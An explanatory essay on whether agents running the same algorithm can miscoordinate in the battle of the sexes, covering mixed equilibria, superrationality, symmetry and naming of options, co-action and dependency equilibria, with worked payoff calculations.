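# Can agents that run the same algorithm fail to coordinate in the battle of the sexes?

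## The game, and what it means to run the same algorithm

In the battle of the sexes, two players want to spend the evening together but prefer different places. Game theory textbooks use it as the standard example of a coordination problem in which the players' interests also conflict. The players cannot talk beforehand, and each chooses without knowing the other's choice. If they pick different places, neither gets the evening together that they wanted.

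Suppose the two players are copies of one computer program, or two people who reason in exactly the same way. It seems that whatever one concludes, the other must conclude too, but this alone doesn't ensure that they meet. Each has the same reason as the other to insist on their own favourite, and the same reason to give way. If both insist or both give way, they miss each other. Whether such players can fail to coordinate depends partly on the game's payoffs and partly on what "the same algorithm" means, which is an imprecise phrase.

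### The payoffs

The players are A and B, and the places are Opera and Football. A prefers Opera and B prefers Football. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B goes to Opera | B goes to Football |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Luce and Raiffa introduced the game in their book *Games and Decisions* (1957), with a man who prefers a prize fight and a woman who prefers the ballet. Their payoffs differed slightly from the table above, with each player getting −1 instead of 0 for a mismatch. In *Expanding the educational message conveyed by the “Battle of the Sexes” game* (2025), Luzzati, Guarnieri and Rosa find the version with zeros in a 1974 paper by the game theorist Robert Aumann, who gave the options neutral names and told no story about a couple.

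The game doesn't depend on the players' sexes, and many authors leave them out. In *Nash Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter, Osborne (2004) has the players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, with the same payoffs as above. He also gives higher-stakes examples. Two officials of one party disagree about the best position on an issue, but will confuse voters if they take different ones. Two merging firms use different computer systems, and each would like its own to become the common system.

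### Where the players can settle

The usual tool for analysing such a game is the Nash equilibrium. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, assumed that each player acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. He defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

If both players are at Opera, A would fall from 2 to 0 by leaving and B would fall from 1 to 0, so both stay. If both are at Football, A would fall from 1 to 0 and B from 2 to 0, so again both stay. If they are in different places, each gets 0 and either could do better by joining the other, so neither of those two cells is an equilibrium. The game therefore has two equilibria in which the players choose without randomising ("pure" equilibria). A prefers the one at Opera, while B prefers the one at Football.

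There is a third. Nash allowed a player to use a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action, and proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium once players may do this. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, works out the mixed equilibrium for exactly these payoffs. Let *q* be the probability that B goes to Opera. Then A can expect:

- 2*q* from going to Opera, since A meets B there with probability *q* and gets 2;
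- 1 − *q* from going to Football, since A meets B there with probability 1 − *q* and gets 1.

Opera is better for A when 2*q* > 1 − *q*, or *q* > 1/3, and Football is better when *q* < 1/3. A is indifferent only at *q* = 1/3, and a player will randomise only when indifferent. So in a mixed equilibrium B must go to Opera with probability 1/3 and to Football with probability 2/3. Let *p* be the probability that A goes to Opera. B expects *p* from Opera and 2(1 − *p*) from Football, and these are equal at *p* = 2/3. Each player therefore goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3.

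Both players do poorly in this equilibrium. They meet at Opera with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 and at Football with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so they meet with probability 4/9. With probability 4/9 each goes alone to their own favourite, and with probability 1/9 each goes alone to the other's. A's expected payoff is 2 × 2/9 + 1 × 2/9 = 2/3, and B's is the same. Either player would do better by giving in and meeting the other at the less attractive place, for a payoff of 1, if the other could count on it.

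The mixed equilibrium is also fragile. A's probability of 2/3 makes B indifferent, but A gains nothing by choosing it over any other mixture. If A's estimate of *q* differs even slightly from 1/3, A should stop randomising and pick one place. A player who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats the two places as equally likely, has an estimate of 1/2. This is well above 1/3, so the player should choose their favourite. If both players reason this way, they miss each other for certain.

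The figures depend on the payoff for a mismatch. With Luce and Raiffa's penalty of 1, each player goes to their favourite with probability 3/5, and the chance of meeting rises slightly, to 12/25. Luzzati and colleagues object that neither version fits the story, because a man who prefers the fight should enjoy it a bit even alone. They split each payoff into a part for company and a part for the event. If company is worth 5 and the favourite event 4, both pure equilibria survive, but the same calculation has each player choose their favourite with probability 9/10, and they meet only 18% of the time. If company is worth 3 and the favourite event 4, each prefers their favourite whatever the other does, and no coordination problem remains. The zeros in the table keep the problem in its simplest form by giving players nothing when they miss each other.

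This doesn't settle what A and B should do tonight. Osborne splits equilibrium into two assumptions, that each player chooses the best action given their beliefs about the others, and that those beliefs are correct. He assumes the beliefs are correct because players have long experience of the game against changing opponents. In a population where everybody has always chosen Opera, a newcomer soon learns to choose Opera. Two players who meet once, with no history, lack that experience. Identical reasoning looks promising because it might replace it. A player who knows that the other reasons the same way might be able to work out the other's choice from their own.

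### Missing each other is not the same as settling for less

Players in a coordination game can do badly in two ways, and economists often use one name for both. Tyran, in the encyclopedia entry *Coordination Failure*, distinguishes them using a game in which the players' interests do not conflict. Each player chooses either an ambitious option or a safe one. If both choose the ambitious option, both get 2. A player who chooses it alone gets nothing, while a player who chooses the safe option gets 1 regardless. Two nervous players may both play safe. They have coordinated, but on an equilibrium that is worse for both of them, and neither can do better by switching alone. Tyran reserves "coordination failure" for this outcome and recommends "miscoordination" for cases where the players reach no equilibrium at all.

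The danger in the battle of the sexes is miscoordination, where A and B end up at different places and both get nothing. Neither pure equilibrium is a coordination failure in Tyran's sense, since moving from one to the other always makes one player worse off. The mixed equilibrium is inefficient, since both players would prefer either pure equilibrium. The inefficiency arises because the players go to different places five times in nine. Two players can therefore follow equilibrium strategies without error and still miscoordinate.

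### What "the same algorithm" can mean

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns an input into an output, which here is a place to go. Saying that two players run the same algorithm can mean several things, and the conclusions depend on which one is meant.

| What the players share | Example |
|---|---|
| The same code | Two phones run the same release of one program for planning evenings. |
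| The same input–output function | One program calculates expected payoffs, another looks the answer up in a stored list, and both name the same place for every game. |
| The same code, with different inputs | One copy receives the message "you are A" and the other "you are B". |
| The same code, with different random seeds | Two copies each pick their favourite with probability 2/3, and each draws its own random numbers. |
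| The same learning procedure, run twice | Two copies start out blank and adjust by one rule, the first among Opera-goers and the second among Football-goers. |
| Merely similar reasoning | Two students who took the same course in game theory sit down to play. |

An instance is one running copy of an algorithm. Its action is *f*(*x*, *r*), where *x* is everything the instance receives as input, including any information about its role in the game, and *r* is any random numbers it draws. (Computers usually generate these numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence.) The function *f* is defined for every input the instance might receive, including those it never does.

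Two players with the same code have the same *f* but may have different *x* or *r*, so knowing only that they share code leaves out most of what affects where they will go. They also have the same *f* if their programs compute the same input–output function, even if the programs have no line of code in common. In one simultaneous play where neither player can inspect the other, this difference in code doesn't affect the outcome. It could matter if the players could read each other's programs, or if one program were so slow that its player missed the start of the performance.

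Two instances in the same game can have different inputs, which is easy to overlook. A and B have different roles, so an instance that knows its role has a different input from its partner. Even when both receive the same payoff table word for word, their inputs differ if one extra line tells each of them which player it is.

Randomness raises a different difficulty, since the mixed equilibrium already contains a shared rule: go to your favourite with probability 2/3. Two instances can run that one line of code faithfully and miss each other with probability 5/9. The figure rests on an assumption that Osborne makes explicit, that the players' choices are independent, so that the probability of any pair of actions is the product of the two separate probabilities. For strangers with a coin each, this is reasonable. For two copies that start from the same seed it is false, because their random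 numbers are identical. (Correlated equilibrium, a wider concept than Nash's, gives up independence and lets a signal link the choices.)

Osborne also points out that a mixed strategy has a second reading, in which nobody randomises. Two-thirds of the people who might play as A always go to Opera, the other third always go to Football, and only who turns up is left to chance. Both readings give the same probabilities, so an observer who saw only how often each place was chosen could not tell them apart. But the A-players all run the same algorithm if each of them randomises, whereas under the second reading they run two different ones.

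When the players learn, they share a procedure *L* that turns experience into a function. One player ends up with *f*₁ = *L*(*d*₁) and the other with *f*₂ = *L*(*d*₂), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are everything that happened to each player during learning, including random starting values. Even if *L* is identical for both players, *f*₁ and *f*₂ can differ because *d*₁ and *d*₂ can differ. If two people with the same upbringing "have the same algorithm", they have it in this sense.

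Similar reasoning is a still weaker condition. The players share neither *f* nor *L* exactly, and their functions agree on most inputs but may differ on the one that matters. In the battle of the sexes, a tiny difference in belief can reverse a choice. If A thinks that B will go to Opera with probability 0.34, A should go to Opera, but at 0.32 A should go to Football.

There is some evidence that similarity can even hurt coordination. *Coordination and Sophistication* (Alaoui, Janezic and Penta, 2022) models players who reason step by step and stop when another step no longer seems worth the effort. If two players believe they are equally sophisticated, each acts on their own conclusion, and they meet only if the two conclusions happen to match. When the favourite is worth enough more than the alternative, the model predicts that each player will go to their own favourite and they will fail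 to meet. They coordinate better when both believe that one of them thinks further ahead. That player then works out where the other has probably stopped, which is usually at the other's favourite, and goes there, even though it is the outcome they like less.

To test this, the economists gave their subjects a test of strategic sophistication, labelled the top and bottom scorers "high" and "low", and had them play the battle of the sexes against players with each label. Players earned 50 for meeting at their less-liked place and 51 or 70, depending on the treatment, for meeting at their favourite. High scorers yielded to low scorers more often than to one another, and the effect was stronger when the favourite paid 70. Low scorers played much the same against everybody. Players with different labels met more often than players with the same label, and the extra meetings were at the low scorer's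 favourite.

This result is about a loose kind of similarity. Two people with similar test scores have comparable skill, which is far from having the same *f*, and the experiment included no exact copies. The model also deliberately leaves out focal points, the outcomes that both players expect because they stand out, and concentrates on reasoning that never settles, where one more step could always change the player's mind. Still, the result is enough to show that thinking alike doesn't guarantee picking the same place.

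We might say that two agents run the same algorithm if they are instances of one program, products of the same course of training, or like-minded friends. In which of these senses must the players agree?

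## Does the same reasoning guarantee the same choice?

Exact copies have the best claim to a guaranteed meeting. The argument for it has four steps:

1. Both instances compute the same function.
2. Both receive the same input, including any random numbers.
3. So both give the same output.
4. Two players who give the same output end up at the same place.

The third step follows from the first two, because a function gives one output for each input. The other steps are assumptions, and each can fail in the battle of the sexes.

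### From the prisoner's dilemma to superrationality

The argument developed around a different game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, traces the argument to a 1966 book by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who did not press it strongly. A player notices that the other is very similar and in the same situation, and concludes that they will both make the same choice, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. Since mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, the player should cooperate.

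Identical reasoning can also lead both players to defect. In the essay *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rapoport tells the usual story of two suspects in separate cells. Confessing cuts a suspect's sentence from five years to three if the partner confesses, and from one year to nothing if the partner stays silent, so the suspect confesses. The other "reasons the same way and comes to the same conclusion", and both serve three years when they could have served one. The suspects make the same choice as each other in both versions of the story, but they stay silent in one and confess in the other, so we can't predict what two players will choose just from knowing that they reason identically.

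The argument's best-known advocate is the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who called it superrationality in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He compares it to arithmetic. A schoolgirl in one county and a schoolboy in another both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, though neither influences the other. If reasoning alone settles a dilemma, every ideal reasoner must settle it the same way. Superrational players know they all reason this way, so they consider only the outcomes in which everyone acts alike and choose the best of those.

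One player's choice doesn't change a choice another player has already made, though many people suspect the argument requires this. Hofstadter answers with a pile of sealed envelopes containing other people's answers to the division problem. Someone who first writes 49, then checks and corrects it to 39, changes only their own estimate of what is in the envelopes.

He also tried the dilemma on twenty friends. Each received the same letter and chose one move to play against all nineteen others. In each pairing, both players got $3 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the other got nothing. Each friend would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. One married couple made different choices, and one friend flipped a coin.

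Hofstadter concluded that nearly everyone had missed the decisive step. But the result also shows how little the argument covers when the players are merely alike. Two of his friends picked at random would have given the same answer only 56% of the time. One of them, Scott Buresh, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, so he guessed that six or seven people would cooperate. He was right about the proportion, but he couldn't tell which people would cooperate.

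Computer programs can meet the first condition exactly, and they can check whether it holds. Howard describes a program that compares its opponent's text with a quoted copy of its own instructions. It cooperates if the two match and defects otherwise. In a tournament with five copies of this program and five players who always defect, each copy earns 13 points and each defector earns 9. The check is so strict that adding a few spaces to one copy would make the comparison fail, though both programs would still compute the same function.

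In the prisoner's dilemma, a program like this can cooperate once it confirms that the other player is a copy, because both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If A and B run such a program in the battle of the sexes, each can also confirm that the other is a copy. But neither of the outcomes where they go to the same place is better for both of them, so knowing that they will act alike doesn't settle where to go.

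### The players know different things about themselves

Hofstadter could send all twenty friends the same letter because their positions were interchangeable. A and B have different roles, so instances that know their roles have different inputs, and the argument fails at its second step.

Counting the role as part of the program instead doesn't help. Howard treats stored data this way, so two copies with different memories count as different types. On his convention, an instance with "I prefer Opera" in its memory and one with "I prefer Football" would not recognise each other. This moves the difference between A and B from the input to the program, so the first step now fails.

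We could make the inputs identical again by giving both instances the full payoff table without telling either which player it is. They would then give the same output, and if it were "Opera" they would meet there. But neither could tell which place it preferred, so neither would have a reason to hold out for either one. Their reasoning would leave out the conflict of interest that makes the game difficult.

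We could instead keep the conflict by describing the game in words that are true for both players: "You and the other player each have a favourite place, and they are different. Go to yours or go to theirs." Both instances then receive the same message and know what they want relative to the other. If they are copies, they must give the same answer, but that answer sends them to different places whether it is "yours" or "theirs".

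### The same answer can mean different places

"Opera" and "Football" are fixed labels, which mean the same thing to both players. "My favourite" and "the other's favourite" are self-referring labels, whose meaning depends on who uses them. A shared rule can use either kind.

| Rule that both players follow | Where A goes | Where B goes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Opera | Opera | Opera | They meet |
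| Go to Football | Football | Football | They meet |
| Go to my favourite | Opera | Football | They miss each other |
| Go to the other's favourite | Football | Opera | They miss each other |

Identical answers guarantee that the players meet if the labels are fixed, but guarantee that they miss each other if the labels are self-referring. The last step of the argument, from the same output to the same place, therefore depends on what happens in the world when each player gives that answer, which is outside their reasoning.

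Whenever A and B meet, one of them has insisted and the other has yielded. At Opera, A has insisted and B has yielded. They have made the same choice if we describe their choices by place, but opposite choices if we describe them as insisting or yielding. The description matters because a program that reasons about places may treat its partner as a copy making the same choice, while a program that reasons about concessions needs its partner to make the opposite one.

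Hofstadter noticed that similarity can prevent coordination in this way. In one of his examples, you and your friend Jane have almost identical taste in music, and two concerts take place on the same night. You want to hear the better one yourself and have Jane report back on the other, since her opinion is as good as your own. But because your tastes are so similar, she chooses the same concert you do.

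### Superrationality gives the players no way to choose

*Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018) formalizes superrationality. It calls an action superrationally justifiable if every player does at least as well when everyone takes it as when everyone takes any other single action. In the payoff table, this means comparing only the diagonal cells, where both players choose the action with the same name, and finding one that is best for both.

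They apply this to the battle of the sexes with the payoffs used here. Both meetings are on the diagonal, but A gets 2 at Opera and 1 at Football, and B gets the reverse. Neither meeting is best for both players, so the game has no superrational solution.

Randomising with a common probability doesn't create one. Suppose both players go to Opera with probability *p*, independently. Then:

- A expects 2*p*² + (1 − *p*)²;
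- B expects *p*² + 2(1 − *p*)².

A's expected payoff is highest at *p* = 1, when both always go to Opera. B's is highest at *p* = 0, when both always go to Football. No value of *p* is best for both. (Tohmé and Viglizzo give 1/3 and 2/3 as the values that maximise A's and B's payoffs. These are actually the minima, where each player expects only 2/3, but the conclusion still holds.)

They attribute this to the game's asymmetry. They define a symmetric game as one that stays the same when the players trade places and the actions keep their names. Players who take the same action in a symmetric game must therefore get the same payoff, but A and B get different payoffs. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, also restricts the idea to symmetric games, arguing that the players' reasoning can be identical only in such games.

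But the battle of the sexes becomes symmetric in exactly this sense if we rewrite it with self-referring labels:

| | B goes to own favourite | B goes to A's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to own favourite** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **A goes to B's favourite** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Tohmé and Viglizzo prove that every symmetric game has at least one superrational solution. This table has two, one where both players insist and one where both give way, and both players get a payoff of zero in each. The better outcomes are now off the diagonal, so a player who assumes identical choices doesn't consider them. The same situation therefore has two worthless superrational solutions under this description and none under the other.

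The rewritten game resembles Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma. A trillionaire offers twenty people a billion dollars for sending a telegram, but pays only if exactly one of them sends it. If all twenty reason alike to a definite answer, either all of them send a telegram or none does, and nobody wins. Insisting on your favourite is like sending the telegram, because it works only if the other player holds back. Hofstadter's solution is for each person to roll a twenty-sided die and send the telegram only if a chosen number comes up. The probability that exactly one person sends it is then about 37%, if the rolls are independent.

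Fourny tried to carry superrationality over to games that are not symmetric, in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017). His method works out what each player could secure by playing safe, discards every outcome that doesn't improve on this, and then repeats the process with whatever remains. In the battle of the sexes, it first discards the two misses. With only the meetings left, A can secure 2 by choosing Opera, and B can secure 2 by choosing Football. Neither meeting gives both of them 2, so the method discards those as well and nothing survives. (He assumes that no player is indifferent between two outcomes, but small differences between the misses would not save either meeting.)

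### A pair of penny games

A and B want different things, but this conflict of interest isn't the only obstacle to coordination. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, a post on a decision theory forum, removes the conflict and finds that the problem with labels remains.

In the matching game, you and an exact copy of yourself each choose heads or tails. If you choose the same side, you both get one point, and otherwise you both get nothing. You know that your copy will do whatever you do, so any definite choice earns you both the point. For example, if you pick heads because it comes first in the alphabet, your copy picks heads for the same reason.

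In the mismatching game, you get the point only if you and your copy choose different sides. Any definite choice loses, because your copy makes the same one. The best you can do is choose at random with equal probabilities, which wins half the time. But if you and your copy draw identical random numbers, you still always lose.

Swapping the words "heads" and "tails" for one player turns the matching game into the mismatching game, without changing the number of options or the payoffs available. Yet a copy, the ideal partner in the matching game, is a bad one in the mismatching game. Tohmé and Viglizzo also analyse the mismatching game and reach the same answer. The definite superrational choices yield a payoff of zero, and the superrational mixture is half and half.

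The post attributes the difference to the kind of symmetry that copies have. Copies are physically alike, so they respond the same way to the actual word in front of them. Game theory normally uses a more abstract symmetry, in which the words are just notation.

### Why game theorists ignore names

There is a good reason to take the abstract view. A theorist labels both the rows and the columns of a table "a" and "b" to keep track of the options. One player's "a" might be raising a price, while the other's might be closing a factory. A recommendation that changed when the theorist swapped two letters would look arbitrary.

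The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten made this a formal requirement in *A general theory of equilibrium selection in games* (working papers 1980, book 1988). They aimed to select one equilibrium for every game, and they required that renaming the players or their options change nothing about the selection except the names. A renaming that turns one game into another is called an isomorphism, and one that turns a game into itself is called an automorphism. If an automorphism exchanges two options, a theory that meets their requirement must treat those options alike.

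Under this requirement, the theory has no basis for recommending heads over tails in the matching game, because exchanging them for both players leaves the game unchanged. Each player therefore chooses at random, and they match half the time. The theory gives the same result for both penny games, as it should if they are the same game, but only because copies lose the certain win they could have had. Similarly, *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes versions of rock-paper-scissors with many players and many options, in which the symmetries rule out everything except choosing uniformly at random.

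The battle of the sexes also has an automorphism: swapping both the players and the places leaves the payoff table unchanged, though swapping only one of the two changes it. *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* (2013) therefore gives a wider definition of symmetry, which lets the options change names when the players trade places. The battle of the sexes is symmetric under this definition. Since the swap turns the meeting at Opera into the meeting at Football, a theory that ignores names can't select either one. Of the game's three equilibria, that leaves only the mixed one, in which the players meet four times in nine.

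### The replies, and what the penny games refute

One reader of the post pointed out that if the players could see that they were player 1 and player 2, they could use the numbers to choose different options in the mismatching game. The post's author agreed, but replied that copies who can respond to their numbers are no longer guaranteed to act alike in other games, and that guarantee was what made copies interesting. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, player 1 might defect while player 2 cooperates.

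Another reader saw nothing strange in the two results. In distributed computing, which studies how separate machines work together, getting machines to agree on a value and getting identical machines to take different roles are separate problems, and a method that solves one may not solve the other. The author accepted the reasoning in both games and had not claimed that one method should solve both problems. The author wanted to correct the expectation that a decision theory built on identical reasoning would be as tidy as classical game theory.

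The two also disagreed about communication. The author argued that messages are useless between exact copies, because each can predict the message it will receive by working out what it would send. The reader answered that copies could each toss coins to generate a number, exchange numbers, and assign the two parts according to whose number is smaller. Both claims are correct, because the reader assumed copies that share a program but toss separate coins, while the author assumed copies that share everything, including how their coins land.

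A more abstract reply was that the two penny games are not equivalent, because the renaming doesn't preserve everything that matters to the players. The author objected that this only redescribes the puzzle, since someone who claimed that the right move in the prisoner's dilemma depends on sunspots could equally well say that games with different sunspots are different games. The objection is fair, but names differ from sunspots here because they are a shared input that the players lose something by ignoring. Both copies read and respond to the word "heads", and in the matching game they win by responding the same way.

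The penny games refute the claim that copies coordinate simply because they are copies. They also show that no theory can both take full advantage of identical reasoning and ignore the names of the options. Taking full advantage would guarantee a win in the matching game, which is impossible for a theory that ignores the names.

The same function given the same input still produces the same output. The mismatching game depends on this, because a copy loses there by giving the same output. This objection also doesn't defeat Hofstadter's argument for cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is worse for each player whatever the other does, so if someone swapped the names of one player's options, both players could still tell from the payoffs which option was which. In the penny games, the payoffs give you no way to tell whether your heads corresponds to your copy's heads or to its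 tails.

In the battle of the sexes, the payoffs match each player's favourite option with the other's favourite, which is a different place. Copies that choose by payoffs alone, without randomising, will therefore always miss each other. Copies that choose by the names of the places will meet, as long as each name refers to the same place for both. Two copies can run the same program in either case, so whether they meet depends on how that program uses names and roles.

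## The best that indistinguishable players can do

Copies that choose by payoffs alone can sometimes meet if they randomise. Suppose A and B can't use the names of the places, so each can only insist on their own favourite or yield to the other's. In symmetric play, each decides by tossing their own coin, and both coins have the same probability of landing heads. The best such rule earns each player 3/4 on average, but either player could earn more by switching while the other kept to it. The only symmetric rule that neither player could gain by abandoning alone earns each of them 2/3 on average.

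### The swap that leaves the game unchanged

Game theorists also use the word "symmetry" for an automorphism, a renaming that turns a game into itself. In Nash's definition, the renaming must turn all of one player's actions into actions of a single player, so it renames the players too. If it turns player A into player B, then B's payoff in the renamed outcome must equal A's payoff in the original outcome.

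Every game has a trivial symmetry, which changes no names. The battle of the sexes has one more, which swaps both the players and the places. It exchanges A's Opera with B's Football, and A's Football with B's Opera. The meeting at Opera becomes the meeting at Football, with the players' payoffs of 2 and 1 exchanged. The two outcomes where the players miss each other, which give both players 0, are unchanged.

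*Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* groups actions into orbits, where two actions are in the same orbit if some symmetry of the game maps one to the other. Here A's Opera and B's Football form one orbit (insisting), and A's Football and B's Opera form the other (yielding). Players respect the symmetry if they give every action in an orbit the same probability, so a single number, the probability *p* of insisting, describes both players' strategies.

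Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium that respects all its symmetries. His proof uses a procedure for adjusting mixed strategies. For each action, the procedure calculates how much its expected payoff exceeds that of the player's current mixture, counting a loss as zero. It adds these gains to the actions' probabilities, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, if both players insist with probability 1/2, insisting has an expected payoff of 1 and the mixture has 3/4, so insisting gains 1/4. Yielding offers no gain. The new probability of insisting is (1/2 + 1/4)/(1 + 1/4) = 3/5.

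The procedure leaves the strategies unchanged only if no action offers either player a gain, which makes them an equilibrium. It makes no use of names, so players who start with the same *p* also finish with the same *p*. In the battle of the sexes, it therefore takes each number from 0 to 1 to another number in that range, and does so continuously. Any continuous function of this kind leaves at least one number where it was, and here that number is 2/3. (For larger games, Nash relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same fact to more dimensions.)

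### What each rule earns

With probability *p*(1 − *p*), A insists and B yields, so they meet at Opera and A gets 2. With the same probability, A yields and B insists, so they meet at Football and A gets 1. A's expected payoff is therefore 3*p*(1 − *p*), and by symmetry so is B's. This is highest at *p* = 1/2, where they meet half the time and each expects 3/4.

But against a player who flips a fair coin, insisting gives an expected payoff of 1 and yielding only 1/2, so both players have a reason to insist, and if both do, they get nothing. At the mixed equilibrium, *p* = 2/3, neither player can gain by switching, but each player's expected payoff is only 2/3.

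The gap between the two rules grows with the conflict of interest. Suppose a meeting is worth *h* to the player whose favourite it is and *l* to the other. If both players insist with probability *p*, each expects (*h* + *l*)*p*(1 − *p*). A fair coin is still best and gives each player (*h* + *l*)/4 on average. Under the equilibrium rule, each player insists with probability *h*/(*h* + *l*) and expects *hl*/(*h* + *l*). When *h* is 100 and *l* is 1, copies that toss fair coins expect 25.25 each, while copies that follow the equilibrium rule expect 0.99 because they almost always insist and meet only 2% of the time.

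### Which rule should copies follow?

This table gives a player's expected payoff from three rules, depending on the rule the other player follows.

| Player's own rule | Other tosses a fair coin | Other insists with probability 2/3 | Other always insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Insist with probability 2/3 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Always insist | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |

Someone who reasons causally compares entries within a column. Nothing A decides can affect B, so A should take B's rule as given and choose the best reply. Nash's definition of equilibrium also holds the other players' strategies fixed. A's best reply is to insist against a fair coin and to yield to a player who always insists. The middle column is the only one where A has no reason to change.

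A player who believes the other is a copy compares only the cases in which both follow the same rule. These lie on the diagonal, where the payoffs are 3/4, 2/3 and 0, so the fair coin is best. Sasidevan and Sinha (2015) argue for this comparison in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*. They consider the standard account inconsistent because it assumes that players know they are equally rational, yet lets each consider deviating alone. Like Hofstadter, they expect players in the same position to reach the same conclusion, and they conclude that each should choose the strategy with the highest payoff when everyone uses it. They call this the co-action equilibrium.

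In co-action, unlike the strictest form of superrationality, the players share a probability but may still act differently. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Co-action players always cooperate as long as a lone defector gets no more than 6. If a lone defector gets 10, they cooperate with probability 2/3 and expect about 3.67 each, more than they would get by always cooperating. Sasidevan and Sinha don't discuss the battle of the sexes, but their general formula covers it if we label the choices insisting and yielding. Each player then insists with probability *p* = 1/2.

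The game theorist Ken Binmore objected that Rapoport's and Hofstadter's versions of the argument turn an individual choice into a collective one, because they consider only outcomes in which the players act alike. Sasidevan and Sinha reply that their players can reach every cell of the payoff table. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer Binmore, because their players still leave out every case in which A and B use different probabilities. A causal reasoner would deny that the players are entitled to leave those cases out.

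Sasidevan and Sinha also claim that a symmetric game always has exactly one co-action equilibrium. The matching game with heads and tails is a counterexample, because "always heads" and "always tails" both earn the full point.

Evidential reasoning also favours the diagonal. An evidential reasoner judges an option by what they should expect if they learned they had chosen it. If A chooses the fair coin, that is evidence that A's copy chooses it too. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) attributes this dependence between choices to the players having similar decision algorithms and situations, and treats it as a logical connection that needs no common cause.

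The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn built an equilibrium concept on this idea, originally to rationalise cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, as Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency equilibria*, explain. In a dependency equilibrium, the players' actions may depend on each other, and each player expects the same payoff conditional on any of their own actions. Portakal and Sturmfels (2022), in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, work through a battle of the sexes with payoffs of 3 and 2. The same algebra with payoffs of 2 and 1 gives a whole range of equilibria in which every outcome is possible. If *m* is the probability that the players meet at Opera, then:

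- they meet at Football with probability *m*;
- both insist with probability 2/3 − *m*;
- both yield with probability 1/3 − *m*;
- each player expects 3*m*.

Here *m* can be anything between 0 and 1/3. If the players choose independently, *m* must be 2/9, which gives the mixed Nash equilibrium. Portakal and Sturmfels prove more generally that a dependency equilibrium with independent choices is also a Nash equilibrium if every action has some probability. As *m* approaches 1/3, each player's expected payoff approaches 1, which is more than the fair coin gives. But this requires the players almost never to yield at the same time, which they could arrange with a shared signal but not with separate coins. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that adding such a signal to a related equilibrium concept for learning agents reproduces every dependency equilibrium.

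Tossing independent fair coins is not a dependency equilibrium. A's coin carries no information about B's, so even an evidential reasoner expects 1 from insisting and 1/2 from yielding. Evidential reasoning therefore supports the fair coin only if the players use it to choose a rule before they toss.

Suppose A's coin comes up "yield". B still insists with probability 1/2, so A would expect more from going to Opera anyway. But if A ignores the coin for this reason, its copy B will do the same when B's coin comes up "yield", and both will always insist. Copies can earn 3/4 only if they stick to the rule after the toss.

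The case for the fair coin is strong for exact copies, because they can't end up following different rules, but it is weaker if the other player might not be a copy. Suppose a player thinks the other will match any change of rule with probability *c*, and will otherwise keep to the current rule. If the player insists slightly more often, their expected payoff changes at a rate of 3 − 6*p* if the other matches the change, and 2 − 3*p* if not. Weighting these rates by *c* and 1 − *c* and setting the sum to zero gives *p* = (2 + *c*)/(3 + 3*c*). This is 1/2 when the player is certain of a match, 2/3 when a match is impossible, and 5/9 when the chances are even. Sasidevan and Sinha likewise suggest that real behaviour may lie between the two rules, and they don't settle which one suits a given situation.

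### Players who share one payoff

The two rules no longer conflict if both players always receive the same payoff. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two self-driving taxis. One group of people needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The taxis earn a shared payoff of 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. The best common rule is for each taxi to toss a fair coin, which earns 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because serving either group earns the same on average when the other taxi tosses a coin.

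Emmons and colleagues prove a general version of this. In a game with one shared payoff, symmetric players' common rule is a Nash equilibrium if they can't improve on it by all making the same small change. Suppose one player could raise the payoff by switching to some action. Let every player in a symmetric position shift a tiny probability ε to that action. The chance that exactly one of them switches is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more do is proportional to ε² or less. If ε is small enough, the gain from single switches outweighs any loss from multiple switches, so the common change improves on the original rule, which contradicts the assumption that no such change could.

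This argument fails for A and B because they don't always receive the same payoff. Suppose each insists with probability 1/2, and then both raise that probability by ε. To a first approximation, A's shift raises A's expected payoff by ε/2, but B's shift lowers it by ε/2. These effects cancel, so neither player gains when both shift, but A would gain by shifting alone.

We can remove this temptation by having A and B pool their payoffs and split them equally, so that each gets 3/2 wherever they meet. A common rule still gives each player an expected payoff of 3*p*(1 − *p*), so the fair coin is still the best common rule. But insisting and yielding now both have an expected payoff of 3/4 against a fair coin, so the fair coin is also an equilibrium.

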